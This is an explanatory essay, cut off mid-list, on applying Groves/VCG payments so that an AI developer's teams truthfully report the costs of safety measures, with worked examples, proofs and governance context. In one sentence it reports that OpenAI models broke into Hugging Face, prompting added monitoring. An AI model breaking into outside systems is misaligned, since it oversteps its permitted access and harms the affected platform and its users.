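# Groves payments for learning what safety work costs an AI developer's teams

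## What the risk owner decides and what only the teams know

Groves payments, in full Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, are subsidies and charges that a decision-maker attaches to a group decision so that each member of the group does best by truthfully reporting how much they would gain or lose from it. The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the idea in the 1960s and early 1970s for auctions, public projects and organisations made up of several teams. At a developer of advanced AI, someone has to decide which safety measures to require, such as more testing before a release, a monitor on a model's behaviour, a filter on dangerous requests, or sometimes a pause. These measures benefit the whole company and the public, but a few teams bear the costs and know far more about them than the person who decides.

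The risk owner is the person or office that decides on safety measures and answers for the risk that remains. A team is a unit of the developer that bears the cost of a measure. Examples are pre-training (which builds the raw model from huge amounts of data), post-training (which turns it into a usable assistant) and product. A team's private cost is what a measure costs it in delay, computing time, staff or lost performance. The risk owner compares the sum of these costs with the harm reduction, H, which is the value to the developer of preventing the harm expected without the measure. If H exceeds the sum, the measure is worth requiring. We assume for now that the risk owner has a fair estimate of H. The risk owner still has to ask the teams for their private costs.

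### Who answers for the risk

The fullest public scheme for dividing this work is the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). The European Commission released the Code in July 2025 as a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to sign. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a signatory that keeps to the Code complies with the Act. The chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, as they state on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

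The chapter distinguishes four roles. A developer that fills them as follows counts as having met its duty to define responsibilities, though it may also assign them differently.

| Role | What the holder does | Who holds it under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversees how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body |
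| Ownership | Manages the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who also run research or product, with operational managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helps with and watches the risk work, and conducts risk assessments | An executive with no responsibility for research or product, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Tells the board whether the risk work is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors as appropriate |

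Under the Code, the owner of a risk (second row) is somebody like the head of product, who also answers for getting the product out. This makes some sense, because the head of research can change a training run and an auditor can't. But it also means that the person weighing a safety measure runs the teams that bear its cost. The chief risk officer has no such stake, but can't decide unless the developer grants that power. So "risk owner" here can mean either the executive to whom the affected teams report or a separate risk officer with real authority over safety measures. The board committee and the auditors don't qualify, because they check other people's decisions.

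At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer share the role of risk owner. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its framework for catastrophic risks, they together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the development or deployment plans that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in the company's governance, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve it when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks other developers already create. The officer also monitors whether the policy gets enough resources and receives reports of noncompliance, so one person holds parts of two roles that the EU scheme keeps apart.

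The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). That summer the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets which safeguards a model needs based on its dangerous capabilities. Anyone who wanted to introduce Groves payments there would first have to find out who the risk owner is.

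A risk owner can't trade every harm against every cost. CSET notes that under the EU scheme, a developer defines in advance how much risk it will accept and should release a model only once every risk is down to that level. Costs matter when the developer can reach that level in several ways, or when the risk owner wants to reduce risk further. For example, a stricter filter from post-training might reduce risk as much as narrower access to the product or heavier monitoring, and only the teams know which would cost least.

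The Code also requires management bodies to oversee that the people responsible for risk get resources appropriate to it, including staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. Information matters most here and is the hardest to supply by order. A chief risk officer with full access can read a team's schedule and its computing bills, but that access won't produce an honest estimate of how a three-week delay would affect a launch, because no document contains that estimate until the team writes one. The same chapter lists incentives for staff to assess risks without bias among the signs of a healthy risk culture, but it has no matching item for costs.

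The comparable American text is much thinner. On 29 September 2026 six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Under deadlines announced in December, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies only "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House wording quoted in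 *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). The pledges are voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. These arrangements may well help a board learn whether a control works, but none of the four layers makes anyone responsible for finding out what the control costs the teams or whether it is worth that much.

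### What a safety measure costs a team

Developers know that safety work burdens particular people. Anthropic describes its published safety goals as a way to force through work that can conflict with its commercial priorities and that needs collaboration, "and in some cases sacrifices", from several parts of the company.

The most obvious sacrifice teams make for safety work is delay. According to ai-today.org's summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models to work on safety and security, and said the decision hurt its position against competitors. A team whose model is delayed this way can lose customers to a rival, or the rival can reach a result first.

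Safety work also takes computing time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI introduced monitoring that adds about 20% in computing overhead. Evaluations use the same supply of chips.

A measure can also make a model slower or worse at something useful. The Code gives the example of safeguards against biological weapons that reduce a model's value for biomedical research, and acknowledges that a more precise safeguard takes more technical effort. The developer can therefore spare the product team some lost performance by using more of other teams' engineering time. Cybersecurity poses the same problem. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) designates Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level, meaning that, with suitable tools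 and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out attacks on many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards at that level. Network defenders want much the same ability as attackers, so a crude safeguard would block legitimate customers too.

Engineers' time is easy to overlook because it is rarely billed separately. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Most of the people who know the run well enough to write this documentation are already busy running it.

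Only the monitoring comes with a number, and that number leaves out what the team alone knows. The finance department can count chip-hours but can't see what a team would have done with them. A team whose chips sit idle at night loses little from a 20% overhead, while a team in the last month before a launch may lose the experiment that would have fixed its product. Everyone can likewise see how long a delay lasts, but only the delayed team knows how much a lost week matters.

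### Why asking is not enough

Suppose a monitor would prevent expected harm worth $10 million to the developer. It would cost pre-training $3 million, post-training $4 million and product $2 million, for a total of $9 million, so requiring it would gain the developer $1 million. The risk owner knows the $10 million figure but not the costs, so it asks each team for a figure and requires the monitor if the figures add up to less than $10 million. A team's figure, called its report, can differ from its private cost. If product reports $3.5 million, the total comes to $10.5 million and the risk owner drops the monitor. Product then avoids its $2 million cost, but the developer misses out on the $1 million gain.

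Under this rule, a team that bears a cost but none of the harm can never lose by naming a higher figure. The higher figure either makes no difference or gets the measure rejected, which spares the team the cost. Exaggerating as much as possible is therefore what economists call a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good for the team as any other choice, whatever the other teams do.

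Some teams will instead understate their costs. Suppose the monitor would cost the product team $2 million, but the team stood to lose $3 million from the harm, say in departing customers. It would want the monitor and would do well to report a cost of zero. That would be true even if the other teams' costs came to $9 million, bringing the true total to $11 million, and the monitor was not worth the cost to the developer.

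None of this is evidence that teams at AI developers misreport. Colleagues deal with each other repeatedly, a team that padded its last estimate may find the next one discounted, and many engineers would tell the truth anyway. But the risk owner can't tell from the figures which ones are honest. A team can also shade a figure without lying, since most estimates are ranges and the team can report the end that suits it.

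Fixing this requires a better mechanism. A mechanism is a rule, announced before anyone reports, that sets what the teams may report, what decision follows from the reports, and what each team then pays or receives. Asking teams for figures and adding them up is already a mechanism, but one without payments. A transfer is money or internal credits that a team receives (a subsidy) or gives up (a charge).

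The obvious transfer, reimbursing each team for whatever cost it reports, doesn't help. If the other two teams are honest, product can report $2.9 million, and the monitor will still go ahead, leaving product with $0.9 million more than its actual cost. But if all three teams add half a million each, the total reaches $10.5 million and the developer goes without the monitor. How much a team should pad its report depends on its guess about the others, so it no longer has a dominant strategy.

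To do better, the designer needs an assumption about what teams want. The usual one is that a team with private cost *c* and transfer *t* (negative for a charge) has a payoff of *t* − *c* if the measure goes ahead and *t* if it doesn't. Such preferences are called quasi-linear. One more unit of transfer is always worth the same to the team, however much it already has and whatever the risk owner decides. Given these preferences, Groves payments set *t* so that reporting exactly *c* is a dominant strategy.

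Neither the EU scheme's measures on responsibility and resources nor the governance rules in Anthropic's policy provide for Groves payments. The case for using them inside an AI developer rests on theory, mostly from economics and accounting, rather than on a trial by a developer.

### Cost, preferences and conduct

Besides a team's costs, a risk owner may not know how the team weighs a cost against a transfer. The payoff *t* − *c* is correct only if a dollar of credit makes up for a dollar of cost. A research group that wants above all to publish first may know exactly what a two-week delay costs it and still not care about the credits it would receive for the delay. Anyone could then learn the group's cost by asking, but the transfers would not affect what it chooses to report.

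A team can hide what it did as well as what the work costs. Suppose the risk owner requires the monitor, and the team says it now covers every internal use of the model but has left out the jobs that the monitor slowed down most. Or suppose a model caused harm, or nearly did, and the team that noticed kept quiet. Economists distinguish hidden information, such as a private cost, from hidden action, such as a skipped check, because the two call for different remedies. Hidden action calls for verification, which means checking a claim against evidence that the claimant does not control, such as system logs, a test by another team or an outside audit. The EU scheme's assurance role and the Accord's auditors provide this kind of check. An auditor can establish whether the monitor ran, but would find it much harder to establish that running it cost the product team $2 million and not $3.5 million.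 Groves payments give a team a reason to report its cost truthfully, but no reason to do the work properly afterwards.

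## How Groves payments make the truth a team's best report

In units of $100,000, the monitor from the earlier example has a harm reduction H of 100 and costs pre-training (team A) 30, post-training (team B) 40 and product (team C) 20. Before the teams report their costs, the risk owner announces that the monitor will go ahead if the reported costs total no more than 100. If it goes ahead, each team receives 100 minus the sum of the other two teams' reported costs. If it doesn't, no team receives anything.

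When all three teams are honest, the reports total 90 and the monitor goes ahead:

| Team | Private cost | Transfer | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 100 − 40 − 20 = 40 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 100 − 30 − 20 = 50 | 10 |
| C | 20 | 100 − 30 − 40 = 30 | 10 |

The scheme works because each team's gain of 10 equals the monitor's net benefit to the developer before transfers (100 − 90). It is also expensive, since the transfers total 120 and someone has to fund them.

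A's own report appears nowhere in the formula for A's transfer. A can report 5 or 39 and still receive 40. The report matters only because it helps settle whether the monitor goes ahead. With the other teams at 60, any figure up to 40 lets the monitor through and any higher figure stops it. Here is A's payoff for two possible private costs:

| A's report | Reported total | Does the monitor go ahead? | A's payoff if its cost is 30 | A's payoff if its cost is 45 |
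|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | Yes | 10 | −5 |
| 30 | 90 | Yes | 10 | −5 |
| 35 | 95 | Yes | 10 | −5 |
| 45 | 105 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 120 | No | 0 | 0 |

If A's cost is 30, an honest report earns it 10. Padding the report to 35 earns it nothing extra, and padding it to 45 stops the monitor from going ahead, so A loses the 10. If A's cost is 45 instead, the monitor would cost 105 in all, and the developer is better off without it. A gets nothing if it reports honestly. If it claims 35 to collect the transfer, the monitor goes ahead, and A receives 40 but bears a cost of 45, losing 5.

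A team has reason to report its exact cost because it doesn't know what the others will report. In this table, A, whose cost is 30, does just as well by reporting 35. But if B and C reported 68 between them, A's transfer would be 32. A would then gain 2 by honestly reporting 30, while reporting 35 would stop the monitor and earn it nothing.

Honesty remains A's best choice even when another team lies. Suppose B reports 55 instead of 40. If A reports its true cost of 30, the total is 105, so the developer rejects the monitor and A gets nothing. A could get the monitor approved by reporting 20, but it would then receive only 25 (100 − 55 − 20) for work that costs it 30. So A should still report 30. But B's lie makes the developer reject a monitor worth having. The developer is certain to decide correctly only if every team is honest, and B has the same reason to be honest as A.

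### The proof

Pick any team. Let *c* be its private cost, *r* its report and *R* the sum of the other teams' reports. Let *x* be 1 if the measure goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. The risk owner sets *x* = 1 exactly when *r* + *R* ≤ H. The Groves payment to the team is

*t* = *x*(H − *R*) + *k*

where *k* is any amount that the team's own report can't change. It may depend on what the other teams report. In the example so far, *k* is zero.

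1. With quasi-linear preferences, the team's payoff is its transfer minus any cost it bears: *t* − *xc*.
2. Substituting the payment for *t* gives *x*(H − *R* − *c*) + *k*.
3. The team can't change *k*, H, *R* or *c*. Its report affects only *x*. It therefore wants the measure to go ahead when H − *R* − *c* is positive and to fail when that amount is negative. At zero it doesn't care.
4. If the team reports *r* = *c*, the risk owner's test becomes *c* + *R* ≤ H. That is the same as asking whether H − *R* − *c* is at least zero.
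5. So an honest report gets the team the decision it wants, whatever *R* happens to be. No other report can do better, which makes honesty a dominant strategy.

In step 2, *H* − *R* − *c* is the developer's total, which is the harm reduction minus everyone's costs, with this team's cost at its true value and the others' as reported. The Groves payment makes the team's payoff equal to that total plus a term the team can't affect.

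*Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (Holmström, 1979) gives the argument in this form for a choice among any number of options, which matters because a risk owner will often be choosing between measures. Each team reports a cost for every option, and the risk owner picks the option with the largest H minus total reported costs. Each team then receives the chosen option's H minus the costs the other teams reported for it.

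Suppose a stricter filter would prevent as much harm as the monitor, at a cost of 5 to A, 60 to B and 15 to C. The filter costs 80 in total, 10 less than the monitor, so the developer should prefer it. Without transfers, B would oppose the filter, because it costs B 60 and the monitor costs B 40. With Groves payments, B receives 80 for the filter and comes out 20 ahead, compared with 10 for the monitor. If B claims that the filter would cost it 75, the filter's reported total rises to 95, the risk owner chooses the monitor, and B comes out 10 ahead instead of 20.

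### Charging only the teams that change the decision

The risk owner can choose any *k* that doesn't depend on the team's report. In Clarke's version, called the pivot payment, the risk owner takes what the measure would be worth if this team had no cost, H − *R*, and subtracts it from the team's transfer whenever it is positive.

For team A, H − *R* is 40, so A's transfer falls by 40 whatever A reports. A now receives nothing and bears its own cost if the monitor goes ahead, and pays 40 if its report stops the monitor. If A's cost is 30, it ends up at −30 by reporting honestly and at −40 by blocking the monitor. If its cost is 45, an honest report stops the monitor and leaves A at −40, while claiming 35 would let the monitor go ahead and leave A at −45. Honesty is better by 10 in the first case and by 5 in the second, the same as before.

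The charge of 40 equals what everyone else loses when A's report stops the monitor. *Incentive-based Decentralization* describes the general principle that a person pays whatever everyone else loses from their choice, or collects whatever everyone else gains. Baliga and Maskin (2003), in *Mechanism Design for the Environment*, call an agent whose report changes the decision "pivotal".

Several teams can be pivotal at once. When A's cost is 45, the total of 105 exceeds H by only 5, so B and C could each also have changed the decision by reporting a lower cost. B pays 100 − 65 = 35 and C pays 100 − 85 = 15. A pays 40, so the teams pay 90 in total, and no monitor goes ahead. If each team's cost were 60, no single team could change the decision and none would pay.

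A team profits from every worthwhile safety measure under the original subsidies. Under pivot payments, it bears the cost of a worthwhile measure without compensation and may have to pay for stopping a bad one, so it would rather nobody had proposed either. Pivot payments therefore need a risk owner who can require teams to take part. Baliga and Maskin argue for compulsion for a different reason. In their model of communities that negotiate over pollution, a community does better by staying out of the agreement, because it can enjoy the others' cuts without making any of its own. Compulsion is easier in a company than among independent communities, since teams can't easily opt out of a management decision.

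### From markets to organisations

Vickrey reached payments of this kind while thinking about markets with too few buyers or sellers. In his 1961 paper *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, he imagined a public agency that buys all of a commodity from its suppliers and resells it. To find the right quantity, the agency needs to know each supplier's true costs. Vickrey proposed paying a supplier, for each successive unit, the price that would have prevailed if the supplier had stopped at that unit. Buyers and rival suppliers determine that price, so a supplier gains nothing by misreporting its costs.

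Vickrey thought the scheme too expensive and doubted that carrying it out in full could ever be justified. Single items looked more promising, and for these Vickrey proposed a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The same idea works in reverse for a contract, where the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. If the risk owner needed one team to run a test, and the test would cost A 30, B 40 and C 20, C would get the job and receive 30. C would still receive 30 if it asked for 25, but would lose the job if it asked for 35.

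*Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (Clarke, 1971) deals with goods that everyone in a group enjoys once they exist, such as clean air. If people are asked to contribute according to how much they value such a good, they have a reason to understate its value and let others pay. Clarke's scheme assigns everyone a share of the cost, whatever they say they want. Each person then pays a fixed charge and a variable charge. The fixed charge depends on the assigned share and on the quantity the group would choose if that person stated no preference. The variable charge covers the move from that quantity to the actual one, at a price equal to the cost of supply minus what the others say they would pay. A person can't alter the fixed charge, so their report affects their payment only through the difference it makes to the quantity. The contributions always cover the cost and usually exceed it.

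*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) applied the idea within a model organisation that resembles an AI developer in some ways. A head coordinates several semi-autonomous subunits, which affect each other only through the head's decision. Each subunit keeps its own payoff. The head also pays it the total that the head expects the other subunits to earn, based on their messages, minus a constant that Groves compares to a franchise price. The head needs no extra information to calculate this payment, not even how accurate the messages are.

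Groves's 1973 paper proved that honest messages form a Nash equilibrium, which is weaker than dominance because honesty is each manager's best choice only if the others are honest too. According to Holmström, Groves and Loeb showed in *Incentives and public inputs* (1975) that the same scheme makes honesty a dominant strategy when managers can communicate their preferences in full. As d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet describe their model, a central agency supplies a shared input to a group of firms and knows only the revenues the firms claim to get from it. Clarke had already proved dominance for preferences that a single number can describe, such as one team's cost for one yes-or-no measure. Clarke's result was therefore enough for the decision about the monitor, but the choice between the monitor and the filter needs Groves and Loeb's.

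The difference matters to a risk owner. If honesty is only a Nash equilibrium, a team that suspects another of padding may have good reason to adjust its own figure, so the suspicion matters as much as the padding. A team can ignore such suspicions when honesty is its dominant strategy.

### The same numbers as a pollution tax

Economists later used Groves payments to regulate pollution, which is closer to the risk owner's problem than an auction is. In the model of Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1980), in *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control*, a regulator wants to minimise the damage from pollution plus what firms spend on reducing it. The regulator knows how much damage each level of pollution does, but only a firm knows its own costs. The firms report their costs, and each then owes

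tax = damage + the other firms' reported costs + an amount the firm's report can't change.

To apply this to the monitor, treat the expected harm as pollution. The damage is 100 without the monitor and 0 with it. Leaving out the final amount, A's tax is 100 if the monitor fails and 0 + 40 + 20 = 60 if it goes ahead. Subtract 100 from both, which the formula allows, and A owes nothing if the monitor fails and −40 if it goes ahead. A negative tax is a subsidy, so A receives 40. The same steps give the other teams their transfers from the first table:

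| Team | Tax before the final amount, with the monitor | Tax after subtracting 100 | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 + 40 + 20 = 60 | −40 | 40 |
| B | 0 + 30 + 20 = 50 | −50 | 50 |
| C | 0 + 30 + 40 = 70 | −30 | 30 |

Subtracting 60 instead of 100 from A's tax gives the pivot payment, under which A pays nothing if the monitor goes ahead and 40 if it doesn't.

Unlike the simpler rule, the tax can punish skipped work as well as false reports, because Dasgupta and colleagues calculate the damage using what the firm actually emits, not just what it agreed to. Suppose A reports honestly, the risk owner requires the monitor, and A then quietly leaves it off, which makes the whole measure useless. The damage returns to 100, so A's tax is 100 + 60 − 100 = 60. A saves its cost of 30 but owes 60. If it had run the monitor, it would have been 10 ahead. This only works because the regulator in the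 model can observe emissions at no cost. Similarly, the risk owner can charge A for switching off the monitor only if they can tell whether it is running.

### Why a cheaper scheme won't do the same job

A risk owner facing a bill of 120 for a net benefit of 10 will want to know whether other payments would work as well for less. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, showed that every mechanism that gives people dominant strategies and always leads to an efficient decision belongs to the class Groves proposed. Two such mechanisms can differ only in *k*, so the risk owner can change only *k* without losing one of those properties.

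The monitor example shows why. Suppose B and C report 60 in total. A's transfer must be the same for every report that lets the monitor go ahead, because otherwise A would pick whichever of those reports pays most. The same is true of the reports that stop it. So A faces two possible transfers, and *p* is how much more A receives if the monitor goes ahead. A wants it to go ahead if A's cost is below *p*, and the developer wants it to go ahead if A's cost is below 40.

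If *p* were 35, A would exaggerate a cost of 38 to block a monitor worth having. If *p* were 45, A would understate a cost of 42 to get a monitor that costs more than it is worth. Only *p* = 40 avoids both problems. The risk owner can still add the same amount, *k*, to both transfers or subtract it from both.

This argument works only if A's cost could fall anywhere in a range around 40. Suppose everyone knows that it is either 30 or 45. Then a transfer of 31 is enough, because A gains 1 by honestly reporting 30 and would lose 14 by claiming 30 when its cost is 45. Holmström notes that such exceptions are easy to construct when only separate values are possible. Laffont and Green's result assumed a very wide range of possible preferences, but Holmström proved that it also holds for much narrower ranges, as long as every mixture of two possible sets of costs is also possible. Delay and lost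 performance usually come in degrees, so a risk owner can't count on an exception.

The result means that if honesty is to be a dominant strategy and the decision is always to be right, a risk owner can't, for example, pay each team exactly its cost, or split the monitor's net benefit of 10 among the teams instead of giving 10 to each. Adjusting *k* can shift money between the teams and the developer, but Holmström calls the uniqueness result a negative one, mainly because Groves payments need not add up to zero. A risk owner who wants a cheaper scheme has to accept some wrong decisions, settle for a scheme in which honesty is a team's best strategy only if the other teams are honest, or find independent evidence of the costs.

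### Paying a team or paying its manager

In the example so far, each team bears its own costs. Team A loses the computing time and the weeks, and the transfer compensates it for them. The risk owner doesn't have to measure A's cost, because the formula uses only H and the other teams' reports. But A must value its credits enough to weigh them against the weeks it loses.

Economists who study large firms often use a different arrangement, in which headquarters pays a manager by a formula. *Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm* (Groves and Loeb, 1979) describes a scheme in which headquarters judges a manager on the division's realised profit. If the manager's message changed the central decision, headquarters subtracts the loss this caused other divisions, according to their reports. This is the pivot payment expressed as a performance score. A's manager would score −30 if the monitor went ahead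 and −40 if A's report stopped it.

Here the cost and the transfer both appear in the manager's score, so it matters much less whether the manager would trade a lost week for a credit. But headquarters has to measure the division's result after the fact, and a mistake in the measurement changes what the manager wants. Suppose the monitor costs A 45, and the accounts include the 25 in chips and staff but leave out the 20 in delay. Under the subsidy version, the manager's score will be 40 − 25 = 15 if the monitor goes ahead. The manager will therefore report 40 or less, and the developer will get a monitor that costs 105 to prevent harm worth 100. This could easily happen at an AI developer, where much of the cost is delay.

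If headquarters can measure every division's result, it could instead give each manager a share of the total profit. Groves points out that this also works and requires less information. But according to *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard*, if managers don't dislike effort, honesty is a dominant strategy under the Groves scheme and only a Nash equilibrium under profit sharing.

Under profit sharing, if B reported 55 instead of 40 and A knew about the lie, A would want to report 15 instead of 30. The reported total would then be 90, the monitor would go ahead, and A would get a share of the real net benefit of 10. This is good for the developer, but A can bring it about only by correctly guessing how much B has overstated its cost.

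Cohen and Loeb (1987), in *Improving Performance Through Cost Allocation*, note that the 1979 model ignores managers' dislike of effort and doesn't deduct their incentive pay from the profits that headquarters tries to maximise.

### What the argument takes for granted

The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes a good deal:

1. **Teams weigh costs against transfers one for one.** In other words, their preferences are quasi-linear. If teams have no stake in the decision at all, the payments are unnecessary. Headquarters can then simply ask, as *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation* points out.
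2. **Each team knows its own cost.** That cost doesn't depend on facts that only another team knows.
3. **The risk owner knows H, and no team can influence it.** If A could lower the risk owner's estimate of the harm, it could change its own transfer as well as the decision.
4. **Teams carry out what the risk owner decides, and the risk owner can check that they have.** Baliga and Maskin assume this explicitly for their communities' pollution cuts.
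5. **The risk owner keeps to the announced rule.** This means requiring a measure whenever it passes the test, making the payments in full and finding the money without disturbing anyone's incentives.
6. **Teams can't escape the rule by staying out of it.** Pivot payments in particular leave a team with nothing to gain from taking part.
7. **Each team reports on its own.** Vickrey's case for the second-price auction likewise assumes that bidders don't collude.
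8. **A report has no effect on later decisions.** If the risk owner uses this year's honest figure to set next year's budget, a team may have a reason to misreport that the transfer doesn't cancel.
9. **Teams know the rule in advance and understand that honesty is their best choice under it.** Dasgupta and colleagues expect that firms left in the dark about how the regulator will set their taxes would exaggerate their costs. Even when people know the rule, they may not act as the proof predicts. When Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes, in *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting*, reviewed the experiments, they found the evidence on whether the mechanism produces honest reports inconclusive.

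## What teams want and what they are paid in

The first premise on that list was that teams have quasi-linear preferences. Teams at AI developers seem to care about decisions that affect their work, but it is much less certain that credits can compensate them for the burden.

### When the risk owner could simply ask

*Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation* (Harris, Kriebel and Raviv, 1982) criticised models of firms in which headquarters shares out a resource and only the division managers know how productive it would be in their divisions. In much of this work, managers had no reason to prefer one allocation to another, so headquarters could simply ask them what they knew. In the paper's own model, a manager with more of the resource can reach the same output with less effort, and headquarters can't observe effort. Managers then have a reason to misreport,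 and the best schemes are menus of internal prices.

The objection would apply to an AI developer if, for example, the monitor used chips that nobody in post-training wanted, which seems unlikely. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kim that every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much computing power they have, and that OpenAI's most intense internal conversations are about dividing it up. The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*, a Bloomberg report from May 2026, reports that access to chips at Google DeepMind influences which projects researchers pursue, which leaders they align themselves with and how fast they work.

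Researchers want other things too. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, told Bloomberg that people work on language models partly for computing power and promotion, and partly to share in "the glory of the big training run". Anna Goldie turned down an offer of more computing power and left DeepMind to start a company. She later got about as much computing power outside, and liked not having to ask "10 layers above me for permission". People who quit may not be typical of those who stay, but a team might oppose a safety measure because the measure would take away its place in the main training run or its control over its own plans, and the team could not use credits to get either back.

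### A credit worth half what it costs

In the monitor example, the harm reduction is 100 and the private costs are 30 for A, 40 for B and 20 for C. Suppose the developer pays in computing credits that each cost it one unit, but A already has most of the chips it can use and values a credit at only half a unit. A then needs 60 credits to cover its cost of 30. It wants the monitor to go ahead exactly when the transfer is at least 60 credits, so by the same reasoning as in the proof, its dominant strategy is to report 60.

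The reports now total 60 + 40 + 20 = 120, so the risk owner rejects a monitor that would have cost 90. A isn't cheating. It would need 60 credits to cover work that costs it 30, and the 40 credits it would receive if the monitor went ahead are worth only 20 to it. But to decide correctly, the risk owner needs to know that the work costs A 30.

The error can go the other way when a team is desperate for chips. In the table, B and C always report 60 between them:

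| A's private cost | What a credit is worth to A | A's best report | Reported total | True total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 90 | 90 | Goes ahead, rightly |
| 30 | ½ | 60 | 120 | 90 | Rejected, wrongly |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 120 | 120 | Rejected, rightly |
| 60 | 2 | 30 | 90 | 120 | Goes ahead, wrongly |

A different formula wouldn't help if it still paid only in credits. Suppose one team has a cost of 30 and values credits at half their face value, while another has a cost of 60 and values them at full face value. Both want the monitor exactly when it brings them at least 60 more credits, so they would make the same choice under any such formula. The risk owner therefore can't tell them apart, even though the developer wants the monitor in one case and not in the other.

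The risk owner therefore needs separate evidence of what a credit is worth to A. If a credit is worth half a unit to A, the risk owner can count A's report at half its face value and double its transfer. A still reports 60, the risk owner counts it as 30, and the monitor goes ahead. A receives 80 credits, which are worth 40 to it but cost the developer 80. This correction also gives A a reason to understate how much it values credits, because a lower value brings a larger transfer.

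Surveys might help. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, asked workers who use AI tools for their hypothetical "willingness to accept" (roughly, how much money they would take to go without the tools) and their actual spending on them. A risk owner could ask similar questions about credits. The answers would be most reliable if nobody's transfer depended on them, which limits how far the risk owner can use them.

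### When each extra credit is worth less

With a fixed discount, A still has one truthful number to report, but A no longer has one if credits lose value as A collects more of them and the risk owner is choosing between several measures.

Suppose A's first 20 credits would pay for experiments it badly wants to run and are worth one unit each. Any further credits are worth half a unit. The risk owner is choosing between the monitor, which costs A 30, and the stricter filter, which costs it 5. If every credit were worth one unit, A would need 25 more credits with the monitor than with the filter to be equally happy with either. Now the gap depends on how many credits the filter would bring:

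| Credits A would get with the filter | A's payoff with the filter | Credits A would need with the monitor to do as well | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 40 |
| 25 | 17.5 | 75 | 50 |

The Groves rule chooses the monitor over the filter when the extra credits A would get with the monitor exceed the difference between A's two reported costs. So A should report a difference of 30, 40 or 50, depending on the other teams' reports, which A doesn't know. Suppose A reports 35 for the monitor and 5 for the filter, and the other teams' reports would bring it 60 credits with the monitor and 25 with the filter. The 35 extra credits exceed the reported difference of 30, so the risk owner picks the monitor. A ends up with 10, when the filter would have given it 17.5. Honesty is no longer a dominant strategy, because no pair of reported costs is best for A in every case.

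Even for the monitor alone, A's truthful figure would depend on which version of the payments the risk owner uses. With subsidies, A needs 40 credits to cover a cost of 30, because the last 20 are worth only half a unit each. With pivot payments, if A's report stops the monitor, A gives up credits it already holds. If those credits are worth one unit each, its truthful figure is 30. The constant *k*, which dropped out of the proof, therefore affects what A wants.

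The problem is smaller if transfers are small compared with what a team already has, because the value of a credit then changes little. It is also smaller if teams can easily find new uses for extra chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives some evidence on this. On 7 August the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Researchers evidently found other uses for the chips quickly, but the figures don't show how much the new work was worth compared with the old.

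### Teams that can't put a number on their costs

So far A has known its cost exactly. In practice a team lead may be sure that a two-week delay is worse than losing a tenth of the team's chips for a month, and still have no idea what either would cost in dollars.

Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, designed a version of the payments for this situation. Their example is a household that adjusts its heating to help balance the electricity grid. Households struggle to say what this costs them but can more easily say which of two adjustments they prefer. The method has four steps:

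1. The planner describes every option by a few features and assumes that a participant's cost is a weighted sum of them. For an AI team the features might be weeks of delay, chip-hours, engineers' time and lost performance. The planner doesn't know the weights.
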